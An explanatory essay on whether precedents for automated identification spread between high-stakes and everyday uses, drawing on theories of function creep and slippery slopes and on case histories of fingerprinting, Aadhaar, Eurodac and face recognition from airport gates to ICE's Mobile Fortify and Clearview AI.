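# Do precedents set in high-stakes AI deployment spread to ordinary uses, or the reverse?

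## What it means for a precedent about automation to spread

Automated systems seldom reach every part of life at once. A border force may scan faces years before a shop does, and a bank may score its customers long before a court scores defendants. People who argue over a new system in one setting therefore argue about other settings too. They tend to predict either that accepting automation in high-stakes uses will lead people to accept it in everyday ones, or that getting used to it in everyday life will make high-stakes uses easier to accept.

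A precedent for face recognition could spread in either direction. An airport installs gates that compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs. Travellers get used to the gates, the supplier improves the product, and a few years later ordinary city shops install similar cameras to spot known shoplifters. In the other direction, someone who unlocks a phone by face dozens of times a day stops finding face scans strange and raises no objection when the police adopt them.

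A precedent is an earlier use, rule or ruling that later actors treat as a reason to allow or restrict a similar use. A high-stakes use is one in which an error can deprive someone of life, liberty, health or legal status, as in war, medicine, policing, borders and courts. Ordinary uses are those in consumer products, shops, workplaces and routine services, where a single error usually does less harm and can be undone. These categories can overlap, since a shop camera that wrongly flags someone as a thief can lead to an arrest. A precedent spreads downward when it moves from a high-stakes use to an ordinary one, as from airports to shops, and upward when it moves the other way, as from phones to policing.

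Arguments about spread often conflate permissions, safeguards, and equipment and data, which can spread separately. A permission makes a use of automation acceptable, while a safeguard limits a use, for example through human review, a duty to give reasons or a ban. Equipment and data can spread without either. A passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut*, reproduced in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015), quotes an analyst named McCue, who held that the tools for assessing credit risk or predicting which customers will switch phone company can also be used against terrorism. That is a claim about equipment, and it doesn't establish permission. A bank's freedom to refuse a loan based on a risk score, a number that ranks the chance of a future event such as default or re-arrest, gives nobody the authority to detain a suspect.

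Face recognition similarly covers two different tasks. Verification checks a person against one stored record, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches many records for a match, as when a camera scans a crowd. Someone who unlocks a phone by face has accepted verification on their own device. A police force that treats this as consent to crowd scanning has adopted the technology without the permission.

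### From the exceptional to the everyday

Gary Marx, an American sociologist of policing, gave the prediction that precedents spread from high-stakes to ordinary uses one of its names. Marx (1989), writing about plans for DNA databases in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, warned of "surveillance creep", in which an invasive technology introduced for limited purposes "silently extends beyond those borders". Video cameras had spread from prisons to offices and shopping malls, and drug tests from nuclear plants to bank tellers and even junior high school students. The FBI had built its criminal histories to fight crime, but most searches of them were now for job applicants.

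Marx gave several reasons why surveillance spreads. Each extension costs less per person once the system exists. What once seemed a shocking intrusion comes to look like business as usual. Interest groups lobby for more, and bureaucracies seek expansion for its own sake and as a kind of insurance. Only the change in what people find shocking involves precedent in the strict sense. The other forces would operate even if mall owners didn't know that prisons used the same technology. Emergencies also contribute, and Marx warns in *surveillance ethics* that war and pandemic carry a danger of "normalizing states of exception".

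His book *Undercover* (1988) had already traced the spread of covert policing to more agencies and more kinds of crime. Deflem (1992), in *The Invisibilities of Social Control*, notes that in this account the limits citizens had sought on coercive policing ironically helped push the police toward deception. A safeguard against one practice can thus help a related practice grow.

Function creep is the wider term for the expansion of a system or its data beyond the original purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. Each step looks like more of the same, so nobody calls for a debate, yet the steps add up to a different kind of activity. A critic writing for the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions treat function creep as an exception when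 it is the rule, because the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems.

Creep can happen entirely among high-stakes uses. Dekkers (2019), in *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*, studied Amigo-boras, a camera system that Dutch border police use to profile vehicles on motorways near Belgium and Germany. The police began using it in August 2012 to check for irregular migration, people smuggling and identity fraud, and from 28 January 2016 they could also use it for crime control. Drawing on earlier writers, Dekkers lists the conditions for such a change: no clear policy on use, an unmet demand, spare capacity in the technology, a shift in politics, and a small first addition that sets a precedent for the next.

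A safeguard also contributed to the development of the Dutch system. After European Court of Justice rulings in 2010, the Dutch authorities limited the motorway checks to six hours a day and ninety hours a month on each road, and the border police turned to data analysis partly to make better use of the hours they still had. Migration control and crime control are both high-stakes uses, so the case shows function creep but not spread to ordinary uses.

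According to the boomerang thesis, methods of control used abroad later spread home. The Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that Nazism had used on Europeans the methods that Europe had long tolerated against colonised peoples. Michel Foucault, lecturing in 1976, described a boomerang effect by which colonial techniques of rule came back to Western institutions. The geographer Stephen Graham updated the idea in *Cities Under Siege* (2010), arguing that armies and their suppliers test methods of surveillance and control on occupied cities, and that police forces at home then adopt them.

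The thesis is strongest in explaining why the high-stakes use comes first. People under occupation can seldom sue, vote or refuse, so those who experiment on them face the fewest consequences where the experiment can do the most harm. But Césaire, Foucault and Graham describe different things spreading. Césaire wrote about the habit of tolerating cruelty toward some people, Foucault about technique, and Graham largely about equipment and military doctrine. Much of what spreads also goes to domestic police, whose use of it is still high-stakes. The thesis supports spread from high-stakes to ordinary uses only where shops, schools or employers then adopt the same practices.

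### From the everyday to the exceptional

The case that precedents spread upward, from ordinary uses to high-stakes ones, starts with intrusions that hardly anyone minds. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) divides intrusions into nicks and chops. A nick is a deployment of technology that makes information about people more widely known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a doorbell camera. A chop carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. The paper's example is a stalker who uses a face-search website to harass someone.

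The mechanism they propose works through US privacy law, which relies on what people reasonably expect. Lawmakers and judges act, unevenly, against chops (large intrusions) but let nicks (small ones) pass, because no single nick does provable harm, the customer usually consented, and the rules assess each act separately rather than the sum. As people get used to the nicks, they expect less privacy, and the next, larger intrusion faces a lower legal threshold. Expectations of privacy also help to settle when the police need a warrant, so habits people form with gadgets at their own front doors can spread upward and widen the state's powers.

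To support the argument, Hartzog and colleagues suggest that the American public would probably have rejected face surveillance and closed-circuit cameras if the two had arrived together. They also note that Google Glass, a pair of camera glasses, met a public backlash around 2013, while later smart glasses from Meta and Ray-Ban were received more warmly. They attribute the difference to a shift in norms. That may be right, but better products could also explain it.

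The psychological half of the case is normalisation, in which people come to accept a practice because they encounter it often. Rhee and Selinger (2021) argue in *Normalizing Surveillance* that findings in moral psychology support the claim that widespread surveillance typically leads people to favour it. They add that if this effect is pervasive, it can weaken autonomy and help start a slide in civil liberties.

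The legal scholar Orin Kerr describes a tendency in the other direction, which he calls equilibrium adjustment. When a new tool greatly expands police power, courts tighten the rules to restore the old balance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for instance, the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to the location records that phones generate. Hartzog and colleagues answer that adjustment is impossible under the current framework, but this goes too far, since *Carpenter*, which they cite themselves, is an example of it. A narrower objection still holds, because courts may correct for a dramatic new police power and still overlook the many small steps that made it seem normal.

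### Settings that keep their own rules

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to doubt both predictions. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that every social setting has its own norms for the flow of information. Each norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. If any of these changes, the flow is a new one and needs its own justification. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about their depression has not agreed to tell an employer.

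Face scans by a phone and by a police camera have different recipients and different terms, since a phone's owner can use a passcode instead, while a passer-by has no alternative. On Nissenbaum's view, accepting face scans on a phone is therefore no reason to accept them from a police camera. She allows norms to change when a new flow of information serves the purposes of a setting better than the old one, but the justification has to come from within that setting.

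This theory is about which flows are appropriate, so people can still draw inferences that it rules out. But it suggests a testable prediction. If people judge each setting separately, acceptance in one should have little influence on acceptance in another, whereas normalisation implies a considerable influence. Surveys on face recognition and experiments on attitudes to AI provide evidence about which account is closer to the truth.

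### How one step makes the next likelier

Of these writers, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the fullest account of how an earlier decision changes a later one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which someone may find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. A and B need not resemble each other, and nobody needs to confuse them.

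The simplest mechanism is cost. Volokh imagines a town considering cameras on street lamps, to which it might later add face recognition and permanent archives. A proposal needs about 55% support to pass, and the voters hold four views.

| Voters' view | Share | Cameras only, starting from nothing | Cameras with face recognition, starting from nothing | Adding face recognition once cameras are up |
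|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras, on principle or because even plain cameras cost too much | 26% | No | No | No |
| Cameras cost too much, but once the town has paid, get full use of them | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| Cameras, but never face recognition | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| Cameras with face recognition, whatever the cost | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

In Volokh's hypothetical town, a direct vote on cameras with face recognition fails with 42% support. Cameras alone pass with 56%, and a few years later adding face recognition passes with 60%, because the 18% who objected to the expense now prefer to make use of the cameras the town has bought. No voter has changed their mind about privacy. The 14% who wanted plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they liked least, and they don't have the votes to reverse it. Volokh stresses that the numbers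 are invented, and some other numbers would not produce a slippery slope. The town could also prevent one deliberately, for instance by buying cameras incompatible with face recognition.

A common reply to slippery-slope warnings is that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh points out that a different majority will be deciding later, and it may be able to stop but no longer want to.

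A second way precedents spread is by changing attitudes. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court approved police use of the pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. When Congress debated the tracking of e-mail addresses and web visits 22 years later, most people on both sides assumed that using pen registers was proper and argued only over whether internet tracking was comparable. Volokh attributes this to what he calls the is-ought heuristic, by which people without the time to study a question take existing law as evidence of what is right. He expects the heuristic to be strongest where few people already hold firm views, the public trusts the legal system and the subject seems to require expertise. These are conjectures, but automation often meets all three conditions.

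Legal analogy is the third route, and it can spread safeguards as well as permissions. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the widow of a dock worker killed aboard a ship in Florida waters could sue for his death under federal maritime law. No federal statute settled the question for deaths in a state's own waters, so the Court looked to the many statutes that already allowed such claims elsewhere and extended the remedy. What spreads depends on the reason people later attribute to the first decision. Some people will take red-light cameras to mean that the state may photograph drivers who break the law, and others that it may record anything in public. Rizzo and Whitman base their account of slippery slopes on this point in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. They argue that actions in law and policy usually need justification, so slippery slopes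 work mainly through the arguments for each step.

None of the mechanisms is automatic, and some work in reverse. Volokh notes that a first restriction on guns might rouse gun owners and make the next restriction harder to pass. An unpopular face scan at an airport could likewise make face scans harder to introduce in shops.

### Four tests for a claim of spread

Volokh wanted to include case studies but decided against it because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway. Four tests reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

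The simplest requirement for a precedent to spread is that it came first. If shops were already scanning faces when an airport installed its face-scanning gates, the airport set no precedent for them. The relevant date is when each began using the technology, not when it was invented, because an invention may stay in a laboratory for decades before anyone has to decide whether to allow it.

The next kind of evidence is that the later actor cited or copied the earlier case, such as a ruling that quotes another, a contract that repeats a clause, or an official who defends street cameras by pointing to cameras in airports. A shared supplier is weaker evidence, because it shows only that equipment moved. The lack of any written record is strong evidence against copying but weaker evidence against normalisation, because people who have grown used to something rarely write down why. Surveys and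 experiments are therefore needed to study normalisation.

When two uses of a technology have a common cause, it can look almost exactly as if one spread to the other. Once cameras became cheap, prisons and malls would both have bought them even if neither had known about the other. Likewise, a terrorist attack can lead airports and stadiums to adopt the same scanner in the same year. The best check is to look at a place that refused the earlier use. If the later use appeared there anyway, the precedent probably had little effect.

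The last test is whether the safeguards spread along with the permission. Hartzog and colleagues describe Amazon's checkout-free system in some Whole Foods shops, which let customers enter with a QR code instead of a palm scan, or pay at an ordinary kiosk if they wanted no tracking. Amazon also said it did not plan to use the video for advertising. A police force that adopted similar cameras would have no reason to copy any of these safeguards. A South Carolina court raised a similar worry in 1823, in a passage that Volokh quotes, when it predicted that future judges would look only to a newly adopted principle and "lay aside the guards and qualifications".

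Testing cases one at a time can't correct a bias in how they were chosen. Suppose that prisons adopt a hundred devices and ten of them later reach the shops. A historian who traces the history of those ten will find that all of them were used in prisons first, even though only one in ten prison devices spread. Marx's examples have the same bias. He does record restraint, such as the fall in the FBI's domestic national-security investigations from thousands to fewer than fifty a year after the scandals of the 1970s, and he calls it the exception, but he doesn't count the cases of spread or restraint.

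Volokh suggested a remedy, which is to study cases where a slippery slope looked plausible but never happened. These cases are harder to find, because people have little to write about when a device stays in prisons. Fingerprints, lie detectors and risk scores became famous partly because a permission or a safeguard spread, or because someone fought to stop it from spreading. Their histories can show how that happened, but not how often it happened with other devices.

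## Fingerprints from colonial contracts to phones

Fingerprinting began with a road contract, though people commonly assume it began as a way to catch criminals and that civilian uses followed. In July 1858 William Herschel, a British official running a subdivision of Bengal, was buying road-building material from Rajyadhar Konai. In *The Origin of Finger-Printing*, Herschel (1916) recalled inking Konai's palm and fingers with the ink of his official seal and pressing the hand onto the back of the agreement. He wanted only to "frighten Kōnāi out of all thought of repudiating his signature". He did not yet know that a print could prove who had made it. He became convinced of this over two decades, as he took second prints from friends and saw that his own stayed the same.

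Around 1862 Herschel asked the Bengal government to require prints on leases, because forged leases were overwhelming the courts in his district. Officials didn't want a new controversy and did nothing. In 1877, as magistrate at Hooghly near Calcutta, he began taking prints on his own authority. He took them from pensioners, then from people registering deeds, and also from each offender he sent to prison, because convicts sometimes hired substitutes to serve their terms. Civil use had begun 19 years before penal use, but Herschel made both part of official routine at about the same time. After he left India in 1878, his successors dropped the check on deeds, as Edward Henry recorded in *Classification and Uses of Finger Prints* (1900).

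The common story is right about the atmosphere of suspicion. Herschel began by distrusting all evidence that Bengalis gave in court. In *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of Chandak Sengoopta's *Imprint of the Raj*, the historian David Arnold writes of "a constant slippage between the colonised and the criminalised".

### How the police made prints searchable

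Herschel's method only handled verification. If a man denied signing a deed, a court could take a fresh print and compare it with the one on the deed. The police had a harder problem. When a thief gave a false name, they didn't know which record to compare him with, so they had to search the whole file using only his fingerprints.

Henry, who became head of the Bengal police in 1891, solved this with a filing system, and two Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, did much of the work on it. The system numbers the fingers from 1 (right thumb) to 10 (left little finger) and groups them in pairs. A whorl, a roughly circular pattern, scores 16 on either finger of the first pair, 8 in the second, then 4, 2 and 1. Other patterns score nothing. The top of a fraction is the total for the even-numbered fingers plus one, and the bottom is the total for the odd-numbered fingers plus one.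 This sorts sets of prints into 32 × 32 = 1,024 classes.

Henry illustrated the search with a murder in Highgate, London, in 1898. The intruder left the prints of eight fingers, but no thumbs, in soft paint on a window sill. Suppose there were whorls on the right index and middle fingers and on the left index, middle and little fingers. If neither thumb had a whorl, the class would be 20/11, since 16 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 20 and 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. A whorl on one or both thumbs would give three more possible classes, so a clerk would need to search four of the 1,024. Within a class, clerks subdivided further by counting ridges, then compared prints by eye. Computers now do most of the comparison. They record the points where ridges end or split, score how well two sets of points line up, and report a match when the score passes a threshold.

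The spread of fingerprinting from Bengal's contracts to the police is unusually well documented. Herschel gave one of Konai's contracts to the scientist Francis Galton for a Royal Society paper in 1890, and a magistrate at Hooghly later sent Galton cuttings from the 1877 register. *Finger Prints and Finger Printing* (Polson, 1951) records that Henry visited Galton in 1893, and that Juan Vucetich, a police official in Argentina, had already built his own system in 1891 after reading a reprinted lecture by Galton. On 12 June 1897, the Indian government ordered the police to adopt fingerprinting. Henry then moved to London, where Scotland Yard's bureau opened on 1 July 1901. According to Watts's *Finger Printing The Early Days*, the bureau's first purpose was to stop offenders hiding earlier convictions.

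This was upward spread by copying, mainly of a technique. The police already had permission to record convicts' bodies, because they were measuring them under a French system devised by Alphonse Bertillon.

Fingerprinting then spread from the police back into civil offices. The post office began taking prints from its lower-ranking staff in April 1899, and by 1900 pensioners, emigrants signing labour contracts and opium growers taking advances also gave them. The Survey of India, the government's mapping agency, circulated dismissed workers' thumbprints so that no field party would rehire them. Henry wrote Part I of his manual, on comparing two prints, for these departments, and Part II, on the searchable file, for the police. The same division now separates a phone's fingerprint lock, which compares prints, from a police database, which searches a file.

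### Did the link with crime hold civilians back?

Henry claimed that there was "no prejudice to be overcome", and Herschel reported no refusals. These claims are weak evidence, because both men were officials describing people who could lose a pension or a land title by refusing.

Resistance was clearest in the Transvaal, in southern Africa, where a 1906 ordinance required Indian residents to register and give all ten prints. Mohandas Gandhi recalled in *Satyagraha in South Africa* that he had consulted Henry's book and was shocked to gather from it that the law demanded fingerprints only from criminals, although the first edition has pages on civil uses. The association with crime helped to start a campaign of refusal. Yet in 1908 Gandhi himself accepted fingerprinting under a compromise that made registration voluntary, which suggests that compulsion mattered at least as much as stigma.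 Stigma was still a concern in 2012, when New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, moved to stop fingerprinting people who applied for food stamps, partly to remove the shame attached to claiming them.

Fingerprinting's association with crime provoked objections when a government singled out an unpopular or poor group, but it did not stop large-scale collection where everyone in a job had to comply. The FBI held more than 114 million fingerprint records by 1950, and Polson notes that criminal files made up less than a fifth of its ten-finger collection. Soldiers, government employees and wartime factory workers had supplied much of the rest. Nobody has measured how many people would have volunteered if they had not been required to comply.

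### From the FBI's file to the battlefield

US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and face photographs. *Defense Management* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the need to the 11 September 2001 attacks and the two wars, which had made it critical for units to identify the people they met and share the results. A 2011 GAO review describes collection both from people encountered in operations and from people who simply wanted to enter a US base. In Fallujah in 2008, Marines scanned residents to issue them identity cards.

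The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, states in *Department of Defense (DOD) Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2* (2015) that the military's central database was modelled on the FBI's criminal one. Like the FBI's, it searches mainly on ten prints, and it alerts staff when a new submission matches a watchlist. The military did not copy the conditions for entry, however. People usually enter the FBI's criminal file through an arrest, whereas living in Fallujah was enough to be entered in the military's database. The military also shares matches with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, so some of the data returned to domestic agencies, much as the boomerang thesis predicts. But all of these uses are high-stakes, so the case doesn't show spread to ordinary life.

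Other Afghan data remained after the rules governing it had lapsed. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* warned in 2022 that the Taliban controlled identity and payroll systems containing fingerprints, home addresses and relatives' names, which Western donors had left behind. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* is more cautious about whether the Taliban could access the data.

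### Asylum seekers and the police in Europe

The European Union created Eurodac by a regulation of December 2000 and began operating it in January 2003. It stored the fingerprints of asylum applicants aged 14 and over, so that governments could tell which member state was responsible for a claim. The regulation did not allow the police to search it.

By 2007, EU ministers were asking for police access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database. The European Commission proposed it in 2009, dropped it from a 2010 draft and restored it in 2012. A regulation adopted on 26 June 2013 gave national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, access from 20 July 2015. Legislators reasoned that police fighting terrorism and other serious crime needed the fullest and most up-to-date information. Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, objected that the existence of the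 data did not justify a new use of it, and that the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers in particular should be searched.

The 2013 regulation passes the test of citation because it names a 2008 decision that had already opened the EU's visa database to the police. It also requires officers to have a specific case and to first try their national fingerprint files, other member states' police files and the visa database. Eurodac is thus a case of function creep with some safeguards, all of it among high-stakes uses. A further regulation, which has applied since June 2026, lowers the minimum age to six and adds facial images. Eurodac's stated purposes now include tracking unauthorised movement between member states and protecting missing children.

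### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar scheme began enrolling residents in 2010, giving each a 12-digit number tied to ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. At enrolment the system searches the whole database for duplicates, while in daily use it checks a finger against the record for one number. In 2013 federal investigators in a child rape case in Goa sought to search Aadhaar for prints found at the scene. The agency running the scheme refused and fought the courts' orders, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court barred it from handing over anyone's biometrics without written consent.

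Aadhaar was meant to stop people drawing benefits in someone else's name, a purpose close to Herschel's. No evidence shows that its founders relied on his example, and Indian governments had faced that problem for 150 years, so the shared problem better explains the similarity. Aadhaar's equipment did have a precedent in policing, because the committee that set the scheme's standards in 2009 drew on the FBI's specification for scanner quality.

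The next dispute was over private companies' use of Aadhaar. Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 let "any body corporate or person" use the number under a law or a contract. On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax by four to one, with Justice Chandrachud dissenting, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. The majority struck down the part of section 57 that let companies authenticate people by contract, because it would open people's data to commercial exploitation. It also ended compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts and mobile numbers.

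The limit on companies proved narrow. *Why the SC ruling on ‘Private Players’ use of Aadhaar doesn’t say*, from iSPIRT, a software-industry group with a stake in the matter, argued that private use backed by a law had survived. Later legislation fitted that reading. An ordinance of March 2019, made permanent that July, deleted section 57 but let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar to verify customers who chose it, and barred these companies from turning away anyone who didn't. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private bodies apply to use Aadhaar for services in the public interest.

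The Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) reports that by November 2026 another 300 organisations, in sectors such as hotels, health care and gig work, had signed up for offline verification, which doesn't query the central database. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) puts ordinary authentications at about 100 million a day. Permission has therefore spread downward from state benefits to hotel desks. The right to refuse spread too in banking and telephony, but it is weaker where the state pays. Since 1 October, households have needed biometric authentication to get subsidised cooking gas. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) treats this as compulsion in practice.

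### The phone

Apple put a fingerprint reader, Touch ID, in the iPhone 5s in September 2013. The phone turns the fingerprint into a mathematical template and stores it in an isolated part of its processor. According to Apple, the template never leaves the device, and a random stranger's finger has a 1 in 50,000 chance of unlocking the phone. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode.

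That error rate is low enough for a phone, which compares a touch with a handful of stored fingers. At the same rate, searching a file of 100 million people, one finger each, would produce about 2,000 false matches, which is one reason police files hold all ten fingers and examiners check doubtful results. The larger difference is who can search. A police record links a print to a name and a history, and any authorised force can query it for years. The owner of a phone can delete the stored template, and nobody can use it to look for an unknown person.

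Touch ID came after all the police files described here, but little suggests that Apple relied on them. Apple bought its sensor maker, AuthenTec, in 2012. AuthenTec had come out of the chip business of Harris, a US defence contractor, but that link is only a shared supplier. Apple said it added Touch ID because many owners never set a passcode. Laptops and a few phones already had fingerprint readers, and sensors were getting smaller and cheaper. British consumers bought the phones even though Britain had scrapped a planned national identity register with fingerprints in 2010. Touch ID and the police files seem to have a common cause, rather than one having led to the other. The association of fingerprints with crime may still have influenced Touch ID's design. Within days of the launch, the US senator Al Franken asked Apple whether the government could obtain the prints, and Apple answered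 that it held none.

Courts did apply one police precedent on fingerprints to phones. American police may take an arrested person's prints without violating the right against self-incrimination, because a print is not testimony. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed officers to use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, comparing this to taking fingerprints. Another appeals court rejected the comparison in *United States v. Brown* (2025), holding that unlocking a phone on command also reveals that its owner controls it and knows how to open it.

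## Face recognition on phones, at borders and on the street

Police need a person's hand to take fingerprints, but a camera can record a face from across a street. Governments and companies also already hold billions of photographs collected for other reasons. Face recognition developed along two initially separate lines, one from a military research programme to passport gates and the other from family snapshots to phone locks.

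### From a Pentagon test to the passport gate

In 1993 the US Defense Department's counter-drug technology office began funding FERET, a programme to develop face recognition for police, intelligence and security staff. Until then, laboratories had tested their methods on their own small collections of photographs, so nobody could tell whose worked best. The Army Research Laboratory assembled more than 14,000 photographs of about 1,200 people and ran each group's program on the same images. Companies were soon selling methods from two of the universities involved, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rockefeller University.

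Police were early to try the hardest task, searching crowds. In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned spectators arriving for the Super Bowl, and that summer they connected face recognition to street cameras in a nightlife district. They dropped the system in 2003 after it had led to no arrests. After the attacks of September 2001, Boston's Logan airport tested two systems on volunteers, and the systems failed to recognize them in 96 of 249 attempts. American police therefore had a precedent for scanning streets two decades ago, but few followed it, probably because the technology didn't work.

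Border agencies chose an easier task. In 2003 the UN's aviation agency made the face the standard biometric for passport chips, so a gate could check a traveller against one stored photograph. Australia opened such gates to the public in 2007 and Britain in 2008. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) instead searches a small set of photographs. Its Traveler Verification Service gathers passport and visa photographs of the people expected on a flight and looks for each passenger among them. CBP lets US citizens ask for a manual document check and promises to delete their photographs within 12 hours.

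### The airport system moves inland

In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported, from leaked e-mails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was identifying people inside the country with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes how it works. An officer photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which also matches airline passengers. If it finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app checks those prints against the Department of Homeland Security's central biometric database. ICE does not let people decline. The department keeps the images for 15 years, including images of US citizens and images that match nothing. By February 2026 agents had used the app about 100,000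 times.

The move inland greatly increased the number of photographs searched. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. With a gallery of 300 passengers, it would produce a false match for about one traveller in 3,300. With a file of 250 million photographs, it would produce about 250 false matches for every face. Operators of large files therefore set a much stricter threshold, which causes the program to miss more of the right people. Photographs taken on a pavement are also usually worse than those taken at a gate. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens.

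Cox also revealed a plan to give local police a similar app, the ICE Task Force Module. It is for officers whose departments have agreed to do immigration work under ICE's supervision. Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* counts 1,220 such departments in 32 states and two territories. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a reference code for contacting ICE.

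ICE's plan to give local police a facial recognition app predates the news coverage of it. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, ICE's privacy office approved the paperwork on 25 September 2025 and listed 24 September as the launch date. That November, CBP released an app for local police called Mobile Identify. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant-rights group, noted in February that the local version was no longer in Google's app store and that it was unclear which departments, if any, were using it. In NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), reporters took the launch date to suggest that some already were.

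The best evidence that one use of face recognition relied on another is in the paperwork. ICE's privacy office decided that existing assessments, including the one CBP had written for its traveller service, covered the Task Force Module for three years. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and its allies had already objected that ICE never made a separate assessment for Mobile Fortify. ICE thus used an assessment written for airports as a reason not to assess use on the street, but the airport service's manual check and 12-hour deletion did not carry over. Borders and policing are both high-stakes, so this is function creep, and the only ordinary element was the officer's phone.

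Three people who had observed immigration agents sued in July 2026, alleging that the Department of Homeland Security illegally recorded them and then revoked their trusted-traveller status (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). If they are right, an encounter with agents on the street can affect how a person is treated at the airport. Court records from Maine show how ICE's records on a person can feed CBP's border screening (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026). The biometric claims in Illinois's own suit against the government centre on Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The department maintains that its methods are constitutional. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged to Congress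 in June 2026 that it had used face recognition on protesters.

### Tags, locks and scraped photographs

Consumer face recognition began as a way to sort snapshots. Google's Picasa in 2008 and Apple's iPhoto in 2009 grouped a user's pictures by face, and from late 2010 Facebook suggested which friends appeared in a photograph. Every accepted suggestion gave Facebook another labelled example. In 2014 its researchers trained a program called DeepFace on 4.4 million labelled pictures, and it came close to human accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person.

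Governments benefited from the same advance. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the best commercial programs for searching large files of portraits failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and only 0.2% in 2018. NIST attributed the improvement to the kind of neural network that DeepFace had used. The technique had spread from an everyday use to a high-stakes one, but people who tagged relatives in photos had not agreed to police use of face recognition.

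Users in Illinois sued Facebook under a state law on biometric data, and the company settled for $650 million. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. Police face searches expanded over the same years, so the high-stakes use didn't depend on the ordinary one remaining acceptable.

Apple introduced Face ID on the iPhone X in September 2017. The phone projects about 30,000 infrared dots onto the face, builds a depth map from them and compares the result with a stored template. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at one in a million. Face ID keeps the safeguards of Touch ID, Apple's earlier fingerprint reader. Its sensor technology comes more from video games than from airports. In 2013 Apple bought PrimeSense, whose depth sensing Microsoft had used in the Kinect game controller.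 Border gates used face recognition before the iPhone did, but there is no sign that Apple needed them as a precedent.

The two lines meet most clearly in Clearview AI, a New York company founded in the same year. It copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the program returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. By January 2020, when the *New York Times* exposed the company, it had about three billion images, and more than 600 police agencies had used it. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* contrasts Clearview with Mobile Fortify, which searches government files that Clearview doesn't necessarily have access to.

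Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, cited an ordinary use to justify a high-stakes one. He compared the company to Google and argued that anything public enough for a search engine was public enough for Clearview. The analogy is weak because a search engine finds pages about a name the searcher already has, while Clearview supplies the name from a photo. Facebook, Google and Twitter all demanded that Clearview stop taking their users' pictures, but police forces still bought the product.

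Clearview's legal position was still unsettled in late 2026. In July 2026 a US appeals court threw out a nationwide settlement with people whose photographs the company had used (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*). In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The company is still challenging the ICO, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). ICE signed a new contract with Clearview in September 2025. The company is also developing a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates (Kimery,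 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

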